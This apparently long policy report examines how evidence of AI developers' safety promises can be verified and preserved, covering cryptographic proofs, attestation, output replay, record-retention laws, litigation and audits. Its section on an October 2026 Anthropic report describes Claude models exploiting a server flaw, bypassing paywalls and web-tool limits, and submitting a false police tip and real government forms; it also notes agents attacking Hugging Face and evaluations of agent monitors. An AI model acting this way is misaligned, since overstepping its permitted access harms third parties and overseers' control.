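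Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the hardware vendor, which in this prototype was Amazon. A vendor that leaked its signing key, or signed false statements, could make any software look approved. Researchers have also published attacks on several kinds of enclave, and some of these attacks require physical access to the computer. This is a problem in a liability dispute because the developer or its hosting company has that access. Attestation is therefore more reliable when the threat is an outside hacker than when it is a determined developer. Running the same job on hardware from several vendors would let each reader choose which vendor to trust, but a flaw in any vendor's hardware could then expose the weights.

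### Replay

In a replay, a trusted checker runs the same model on a logged request and compares the result with the logged reply. Identical requests do not always give identical replies, which complicates what otherwise seems the simplest of the three techniques.

A model can give different replies to the same request because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds each sum back to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. The order of additions inside a graphics processor depends on the type of processor, the software and how many other requests it is handling at the time. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter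 and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one request gave 80 different replies, although the model was always supposed to choose its most likely token.

The checker can get around this by feeding the logged text into the model and checking which token the model would have produced at each position, rather than generating a new reply. Karvonen and colleagues also give the checker the original random seed. Over 98% of tokens then match exactly, and where they differ, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Processing existing text is often three to five times as fast as generating it, so replaying 1% of requests might add only 0.2% to 0.3% to a developer's computing bill.

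The tests compared honest and deliberately altered runs of three models with up to 30 billion parameters. Detection was scored on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, with false alarms limited to 1%. The method scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens when the provider had stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, a common way to save money. Detecting compression of the model's working memory usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest runs came from different types of hardware, the standard score could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness in one of the models.

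Other methods compare the model's internal values. In *TOPLOC* (2025), by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, the provider stores a fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the final layer, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker recomputes the values and allows small differences. In the published tests, this method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. At most 28 of the 128 values disagreed in rough size in honest runs on different hardware and software, compared with at least 67 when the prompt was secretly altered. The researchers set the limit at 38 disagreements after analysing errors in these same experiments, so the perfect score slightly overstates the method's accuracy, though the gap between honest and altered runs is wide. They expect slight changes to a prompt or to the weights to be much harder to detect.

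Fingerprints of internal values have a worse weakness for a custodian. Karvonen and colleagues explain that they show the model could have processed a text, not that the model wrote it. The developer could therefore invent a harmless reply, run the real model over it once and store valid fingerprints. Checking the tokens against the random seed mostly prevents this, as long as the developer cannot choose the seed. Otherwise it could try many seeds until one produced a reply it liked. To prevent this, the custodian could supply the seed, or the developer could deposit a sealed hash of it before the request arrives.

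The checker also needs the weights, the full request and any hidden instructions. Song notes that customers of a closed model have none of these, so someone the developer trusts with them would have to run the replay. The developer would also have to keep every old model, since replaying a June 2026 output in 2030 requires the version that produced it. Even then, a single short command may contain too few tokens to reveal which version of the model produced it, because a slightly altered model often matches the original on more than 95% of tokens.

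### Comparing the three

| Method | Cost | Who sees the secrets | What a reader must trust | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 40 to 95 times the cost of running the model | Only the developer, if the system hides the weights | The cryptography and the checking software | The output follows from this model and this input |
| Attestation | About 2.2 times ordinary running costs in the prototype | Nobody outside the enclave, unless its protection fails | The hardware vendor and whoever can reach the machine | Approved software started on genuine hardware |
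| Replay | Up to about one extra run for each sampled request | The checker | The checker and its limits for acceptable differences | The output is close to what this model would give |

Some older comparisons make proofs look impractical, apparently because they overstate the proving time. Solberg gives 803 seconds as the time zkLLM takes to prove all 2,048 tokens of a text. Ong and colleagues multiply 803 seconds by the number of tokens, which leads them to estimate 18 days for a reply of 2,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues repeat that estimate.

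*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, sampling for large volumes of activity, and secure hardware where people trust it. The costs above support that division. A developer could attest its gateway continuously, let an auditor replay a random sample of requests, and reserve zero-knowledge proofs for requests that lead to lawsuits.

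### What a proof could show about the filter

A proof about the coding agent's model would not cover the filter, which is a separate program. Song likewise excludes classifiers outside the model from the first version of *FlashProve-Next*, though a provider could commit to each one separately. For 10 June, the developer would need evidence about the gateway and its filter.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggested running the gateway on hardware that can attest to its software. This would show that the approved gateway program, including the filter, started that morning. But if an engineer switched the filter off in the settings at 12:00, the program's measurement would stay the same. To reveal the change, the gateway would have to produce a new attestation every minute that included a hash of its current settings and the custodian's latest random value. The attestation from 14:20 would then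 show that the filter was off. If the developer had withheld that attestation, the custodian could at least ask about the gap.

A zero-knowledge proof could add facts from the confidential records. If the developer sealed its list of approved addresses on 1 March, it could prove that 203.0.113.40 was not on the list without revealing any other address. As in ZKAudit's second step, it could also calculate a result from the whole log and prove that the result is correct without showing any customer's entry. For example, it could count the commands that left the gateway without a filter check between 12:00 and 18:00. The count would include only logged commands, and the developer would have little reason to volunteer the proof if the number was embarrassing.

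Suppose the filter had been on, and the damaged company's address was on the approved list because the company also hosted a popular code library. A proof could show that the gateway called the filter, and that the filter checked the address against the sealed list and let the command through as designed. It could not show that the list was sensible or that an address-based filter was an adequate safeguard for an agent that can delete files, which are questions for expert evidence.

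A proof also could not show that the promise covered this agent. If the customer was using a trial version on its own computers, the developer might argue that this was not one of its "deployments". Even if the attestation and the count of unfiltered commands were both correct, the court would still have to interpret that word in version 3 of the framework.

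## Evidence held by the developer

All of these techniques depend on records, and at present the developer nearly always keeps them. But there are decent reasons to leave the records there, and the law already forbids developers to discard some of them.

### The case for leaving records in place

The developer has the most context. Entry 48,213 shows the filter was off, but an investigator will also want the maintenance waiver, the alert at 13:05, the gateway's software as it stood that day, and a conversation with an engineer who understands all three. The developer can also search its records for kinds of problems nobody had thought of in June. A custodian with only fingerprints cannot search the records, and one with full copies would struggle to interpret another company's systems.

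Leaving the records with the developer also means fewer copies of people's private conversations. When a user deletes a chat, the developer has to erase it in one place rather than two. Engineers may also write more frankly in incident notes if they don't expect outsiders to read them, though this is hard to measure, and a court can order the company to disclose the notes anyway.

All of this assumes that the records survive, and that the developer hands over the ones that hurt it.

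### What developers have to keep

| Source of the duty | What the developer keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The unredacted text of safety documents it published with redactions | Five years |
| Illinois law | The full report of its annual audit | While a frontier model is in deployment, plus five years |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 (high-risk systems) | Technical documentation, quality-management records and the declaration that the system complies | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
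| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Documentation of each model, and of how the developer assessed and reduced the risks of its most capable models | Ten years after the model goes on the market |
| The same code | Information about serious incidents | At least five years |

The Illinois details come from the General Assembly's engrossed bill, which predates the text the governor signed. The engrossed bill does not specify when the five years begin. If they begin at publication, our developer could discard the unredacted version 3 on 1 March 2031, unless a lawsuit required it to keep the text longer.

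The Illinois bill requires a developer to keep each audit report for as long as "a frontier model" is in deployment, not necessarily the model that the auditor examined, so a developer that always has some model in use might have to keep every report indefinitely. The developer must also publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send one to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The bill gives both offices access to the report only with the permitted redactions, and lets the developer stop the auditor from copying or keeping confidential material. The developer may therefore hold the only complete set of evidence behind the audit.

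Lawmakers have postponed the EU AI Act's ten-year rule for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Under separate rules that have applied since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, must keep their technical documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The code of practice is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

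The law preserves a developer's promises better than it preserves evidence that they were broken, because nearly everything in the table is a document about a system rather than a record of what the system did. Apart from the one covering information about serious incidents, none of these duties would preserve the gateway's log of 10 June. The AI Act's six-month rule for logs would probably not cover a general coding agent.

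### The deleted chats in *In re OpenAI*

A federal court in New York has combined the copyright cases against OpenAI as *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. These cases are probably the best test so far of what happens when an AI developer holds the evidence that could be used against it.

After The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023, OpenAI continued to delete chats under its usual policy, which removes a conversation from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. The publishers objected that some of these chats were evidence, because people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep everything it would otherwise delete, which she described as "the output log data that OpenAI has been destroying".

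OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users, conflicted with privacy laws, and relied on speculation about why people delete chats. It also complained about the engineering work involved. Judge Wang declined to reconsider, and in June District Judge Sidney Stein declined to overrule her. The order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the university version, and business customers whose contracts forbid OpenAI to store their data.

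The continuing duty ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved two weeks later. OpenAI still had to retain what it had already saved and keep preserving chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

The order was in force for four and a half months of a dispute that had lasted 21 months. For more than sixteen months before the order, chats that users deleted normally disappeared within weeks. Under American law, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it anticipates a lawsuit, and courts can sanction it for losing that evidence. But this general duty did not stop the deletions, and the company began preserving these chats only when a judge ordered it to. The company in the filter example would be in a much worse position, because it may take months to trace the damage to an AI agent and cannot ask a court to order that evidence be preserved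 until it does.

The parties then fought over the sample of 20 million logs, which OpenAI wanted to search itself before handing anything over. Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not explained how the disclosure would endanger users' privacy, given the court's limits on it. She later refused to reconsider, eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports. On 5 January 2026 Judge Stein upheld her rulings as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

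Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains the reasoning. Even chats containing none of the publishers' material could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission. Judge Wang relied on three protections for users: the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the publishers could do with the logs. Outside copyright cases too, records can be relevant without containing the material in dispute, and a developer that searches its own records finds what it considers relevant. In the filter example, it might search for the damaged company's name and miss the entry about the filter, which doesn't contain that name.

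The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024. It presumably lacks chats from that period that users deleted before the preservation order. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that, in the week of Judge Stein's ruling, the publishers called for sanctions and asked OpenAI to retrieve what could be millions of deleted chats. After more than two years of litigation, the two well-funded sides still could not agree on what OpenAI had kept or how well it could search those records.

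### Crash records at Tesla and Cruise

Car companies have held comparable evidence for longer. At two of them, genuine records did not reach the people who needed them.

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for his phone. Evidence in the resulting case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, showed that within about three minutes of the crash the Model S had bundled its video and sensor data into one file, uploaded the file to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla gave a police investigator some data from the car's entertainment system but not this file, and later told the plaintiffs that it did not have the file.

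In 2024 the plaintiffs' expert, Alan Moore, examined a forensic copy of the car's Autopilot computer. He recovered the crash data from it with help from a hacker who specialises in Teslas. According to the news site Electrek's account of the trial, the computer also still held the uploaded file's name, its location on Tesla's server and its SHA-1 hash. Tesla then found the file. It denied hiding the data deliberately.

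In August 2025 a jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, but the state AI laws require developers to keep unredacted documents for only five years.

The plaintiffs were lucky that the car kept traces of the upload and that their expert could access its computer. An AI agent that runs in a data centre leaves no such evidence with its victim.

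Staff at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, gave an incomplete account of a crash they had on record. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, within a day and update the report after ten days, but it left the dragging out of both reports.

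California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video Cruise showed it on 3 October ended before the robotaxi began to pull over, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators over a poor internet connection. They did not mention the dragging, which more than 100 employees already knew about, and relied on the video to show it.

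The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million. Two months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Tesla failed to produce a crash file that was on its servers, and Cruise wrote reports that omitted the worst part of its own video. The findings against the two companies do not depend on either having altered the original record, and both originals would have passed an integrity check.

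### Anthropic's report of October 2026

In July, Anthropic searched cybersecurity tests for its own mistakes. It then extended the review to other evaluations and to its staff's use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts Claude's actions into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web-access tool.

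Only someone with the transcripts could have explained most of these cases. In one, described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to finish the calculation. The university's logs might show strange requests, but they would not show that a model made them to complete a calculation. In another case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.

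The false police tip is the clearest example of how the two sides' records differ. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, writing that it had seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. The police held that text in a spam folder. Anthropic's transcript also contained the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic judged from the transcript that the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

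According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. By these dates, Anthropic took 72 days to find the incident and another nine to report it. But the discovery date comes from Anthropic, and the police have no independent way to check it.

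Other cases took a long time to reach the public. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a break-in during a cybersecurity test in January 2026 that Anthropic did not disclose until September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. Nobody had processed them when they came to light.

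Anthropic also decided how much outsiders learned. It told the affected agencies and the White House but withheld the organisations' names from the public, saying that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. Those are fair reasons, but without the names readers cannot compare Anthropic's account with anyone else's records. The public could identify Philadelphia because the police issued their own statement. Georgia became known as another case after Axios reported that Claude had bypassed a paywall to reach the state's voter counts. Reuters' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed this on 25 October and said Claude had not touched the voter registration system.

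State incident rules would probably not have forced an earlier disclosure. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours. The Illinois bill defines such incidents to include deaths and injuries, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A false tip does not qualify, and neither would our agent's destruction of one company's servers, unless the damage exceeded a billion dollars. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the Trump administration told AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents on the day Anthropic published its report. Companies that comply fully can still notify people only of incidents they have found.

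### What a deposited hash would have exposed

| Case | What went wrong | Would a hash deposited at the time have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter example | The developer edits the log in September | Yes |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Tesla said it did not have a file that was on its servers | Yes, if the deposit carried a label that the plaintiffs could find |
| *In re OpenAI* | OpenAI deleted chats that might have been evidence | Partly: the hash would show that a record had existed, but not what it contained |
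| Cruise | Reports left out part of the event | No |
| Anthropic's police tip | Nobody noticed for 72 days | No |

The Tesla case is the closest to a working example, because the car's computer had in effect kept a deposit. The hash was evidence that the file had once existed, and the file's name and location showed the plaintiffs what to ask for. SHA-1's known weakness matters little here, because the file already existed when the car stored its hash. The name and location were as important as the hash. If Tesla had put the file into a Merkle tree with a million others and deposited only the root, the plaintiffs would have learned nothing from the deposit. A custodian therefore needs a short index of what each deposit covers, such as "gateway log, 10 June, 12:00 to 18:00".

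If OpenAI had deposited a root hash and a record count each day, those deposits would have established how many chat records disappeared and roughly when. But a gap would not be suspicious in itself, since users delete chats for many reasons and the developer often has a duty to comply with their deletion requests.

Hashes could also have helped protect the sample against selective omission. If one conversation in a million reproduced an article, a fair sample of 20 million would contain about 20 such conversations, and a dishonest company could leave them all out. To prevent this, a custodian could choose the numbers of the logs at random and require an inclusion proof for each. However, removing a user's name changes a log's hash, so the edited copy would fail the check. The developer would have to split each log into small pieces, add a random value to each piece, and hash the pieces separately.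 It could then replace any piece it removed with that piece's hash, and the publishers could see where something was missing and verify the rest.

Cruise's reports would have passed any such test, because the full video and the report would each have matched their hashes. A regulator that received a shortened file could have found that it didn't match the deposit. But regulators watched the video on a call, so they had no file to hash, and a deposit would not have prompted anyone to mention the dragging.

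In the case of the police tip, a hash of the transcript deposited in July would show that Anthropic had not rewritten it before publishing its account. The police would not have learned from the hash that the transcript existed or that it concerned them. Hashes could also provide limited evidence of when Anthropic discovered the tip. If Anthropic had deposited a hash of its first internal report of the tip on 28 September, it could later prove that somebody knew by then, but not that nobody had known in August, because an earlier email might never have been deposited.

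Hashes are best at exposing rewritten logs, but a rewritten log was not the central problem in any of the four real cases. Companies may rarely rewrite their logs, but when only the developer holds them, outsiders would seldom be able to tell.

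## Evidence held by auditors

An auditor may have seen the developer's log before anyone had a reason to change it. The auditor can also question the network duty manager about the alert at 13:05 and judge whether the filter was adequate. How much the auditor can help a court years later depends on what it examined and kept.

### What is in an auditor's files

Financial auditors' files, called *working papers*, contain the samples the auditor drew, interview notes, test results, copies of some documents, and the reasoning behind the final opinion. AI evaluators gather similar material. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a February 2026 report, lists five passages that Anthropic redacted from the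 public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Some of this evidence would not exist without the auditor. For example, a company's dated written answer to an auditor records what it told an outsider on that day. In a dispute about what the company knew, that answer could be more useful than the gateway log.

However, the files cover only what the auditor examined. If an auditor tests a year of filter logs by picking 20 days at random, the chance of including 10 June is 20 in 365, or about 5%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to pick 347 days. If the developer supplies the whole log, the auditor can use a computer to search every entry for an outage, but has to trust that the log is complete.

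Auditors sometimes have more records than they can read in the time available. In July 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside researchers who investigated had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Working papers from an audit like this should include the agents' instructions and outputs, so that others can check later whether an agent overlooked an important entry.

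### What each level of audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The system had certain properties, if that information was accurate |
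| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at the company as a whole | Whether the company's practices, as well as its system, support its claims |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Similar conclusions that depend less on the company's word |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, using methods that should withstand deception | The company did not deceive the auditor in any way that matters |

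In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and considered the two higher levels not yet feasible.

An AAL-1 auditor who visited the developer in our example in May could report that the filter blocked every forbidden address the auditor tried. An AAL-2 auditor might also read the maintenance waivers and notice that staff often overran them, which would be a useful warning about June. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out a second gateway that the developer had hidden. For now, auditors who assess a log still have to assume some honesty from the developer.

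Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. For example, a finding from May that assumed a filter was working would lapse at 12:00 on 10 June if the filter stopped working then and the auditor's monitoring could detect the change.

### Illinois requires audits and California requires files

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The signed act, Public Act 104-0538 (Illinois General Assembly), has the same audit provisions as the engrossed bill. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's framework and transparency rules. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions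 of published documents.

However, the developer may restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It may also insist that the auditor do all the reading on the developer's premises.

California's AB 1405, signed on 9 September 2026, regulates auditors. Its text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires registered auditors to keep, for at least ten years, whatever they gave the client under the law and any documents needed to show the basis of their results.

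| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| What must the auditor keep? | The audit provisions do not specify anything | Its report and the supporting documents, for at least ten years |
| May the developer forbid copying? | Yes, for the listed reasons | The law does not address this |
| What must the report disclose about the evidence? | The audit's method and the nature of the information reviewed | Any material gaps in evidence or access |
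| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the result | No interest likely to impair objectivity, no auditing of one's own work, and no job talks with the client during the audit |

Suppose the outage happened in June 2028 and an Illinois auditor arrives that October. The auditor reads the gateway log on the developer's computer, in a room where it may not take notes. In its report, it finds substantial compliance with one material deviation, a filter outage in June. Two years later the damaged company sues, and the developer produces a log showing the filter off only from 12:00 to 12:30, the period the maintenance waiver allowed. The auditor remembers a much longer outage but has no copy of the log. Its signed report is genuine and mentions the outage, but does not give the hours.

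The act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which in American financial auditing require auditors to document their work and keep the documents for at least five years. An auditor could therefore argue that it cannot do a proper audit under a complete ban on notes. But the act expressly permits restrictions on note taking, and no court has yet had to reconcile that permission with the documentation standards. Lawmakers evidently expected some working papers to exist, because the act exempts them from freedom-of-information requests if they reach the state, though the audit provisions do not require the auditor to send them there.

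A modest fix would be to let the auditor hash every file it reads and keep a list of the hashes. Here the auditor could have used the list to show that the developer's later version of the log differed from the one it had read. The auditor would need to run its own hashing software, or at least software it could inspect. A developer might object that a hash is a kind of note, so the audit contract should explicitly allow the auditor to keep hashes.

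California's rule also has gaps. No California law requires a developer to commission an audit, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, though a companion law, SB 813, may make an audit helpful in a lawsuit. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may conduct covered audits, and an executive order has brought forward the opening of the register to 2027. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules are exempt from AB 1405's detailed rules on reports and independence, but not from the ten-year rule.

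AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and it has auditors state which California laws they audit under. An audit done only for Illinois would therefore probably fall outside it. Since the two states require similar frameworks, a developer might commission one audit for both, and the ten-year rule would then apply. California requires the auditor to keep supporting documents but gives it no right to take them from the client. If the developer forbade copying, the auditor would have to negotiate, decline the job, or disclose in its report that it lacks the documents, which might not be enough.

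### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Access is currently voluntary, so the companies and their evaluators negotiate the terms. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore gives evaluators the confidential information and has them publish evidence and conclusions.

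Six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what was redacted. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

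The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the narrow redactions announced in October. The work began in August, before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

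METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which outsiders cannot weigh. But METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A court could use such a table to request particular items, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* did with the file name.

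OpenAI's terms have varied more. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and that the researchers used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". OpenAI received a full 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

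On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer. OpenAI may redact even the evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.
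- **METR** is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which the model learns from rewards.
- **Transluce** has a six-week pilot on site, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.
- **Goodfire** is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

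Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms appear in thezvi's review, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is the most serious omission for a promise like our developer's.

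The assessors also have limited access to the people who might know about an outage. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that only two of the four seem able to interview employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

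The right to publish a finding does not give an evaluator the right to keep the evidence for it. Evaluators who work on a company's computers in its building presumably leave most of the evidence there. If METR had found the filter outage under the July terms, its summary might have survived, but the log would have stayed with the developer.

### Andersen's shredders and two cases of altered files

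An auditor that keeps the evidence can also destroy it. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In October 2001, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began asking about Enron's accounts, Andersen's managers reminded staff of a policy to keep one central file of material supporting the audit and discard the rest. The policy also barred staff from destroying relevant material if someone threatened to sue. Staff deleted computer files and shredded paper, tons of it according to prosecutors. They stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC subpoenaed the firm.

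A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm gave up auditing public companies that summer. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had not properly required jurors to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. When Andersen destroyed the evidence, it had its own liability to worry about, so it had nearly as much reason as Enron to want the papers gone.

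Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation punishable by up to 20 years in prison. SEC rules require auditors of public companies to keep their papers for seven years, including those that contradict their final opinion. A new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, set a deadline for completing the file, originally 45 days after the auditor released its report and since cut to 14. After that, auditors may not remove anything, and any addition must show who made it, when and why.

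These rules did not stop auditors from altering papers. In December 2016 the board fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million, its largest penalty at the time, and sanctioned twelve former partners and employees. The firm had issued a false audit report on the airline Gol, and its staff altered the working papers before an inspection in 2012. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million. Its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, then revised working papers for some of those audits after the firm had issued its opinions. The case also involved cheating on training exams.

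In both cases the firm still controlled the file. The Brazilian staff altered theirs after the deadline for completing it, so a hash of the completed file, deposited with an outsider, would have exposed the change. KPMG's staff revised theirs within the 45 days allowed for completing it, so a hash would have exposed the revisions only if the firm had deposited it when it issued its opinion. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their documents for ten years, three more than the SEC does, but sets no date for completing the file. It also provides for investigations after complaints rather than routine inspections, so an altered file might go undiscovered for all ten years.

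### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, slightly more than half of it for work other than auditing. Several current proposals would also have AI developers hire their own examiners. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026 that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations. LawAI argues that these verifiers would have a financial reason to be lenient because the developers would typically select and pay them.

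Supporters of private verification reply that verifiers understand the technology better than any government agency, that competition between them will improve their standards, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. But competition could lower standards if developers can choose the least demanding verifier. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.

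Refusing payment helps, but an unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free credit for using the company's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. A METR employee has nevertheless testified about soft pressure on evaluators. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may worry that it won't be invited back, and both Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Developers' employees also have reasons to be cautious. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, and all three say the November terms make it easy for the company to hide things.

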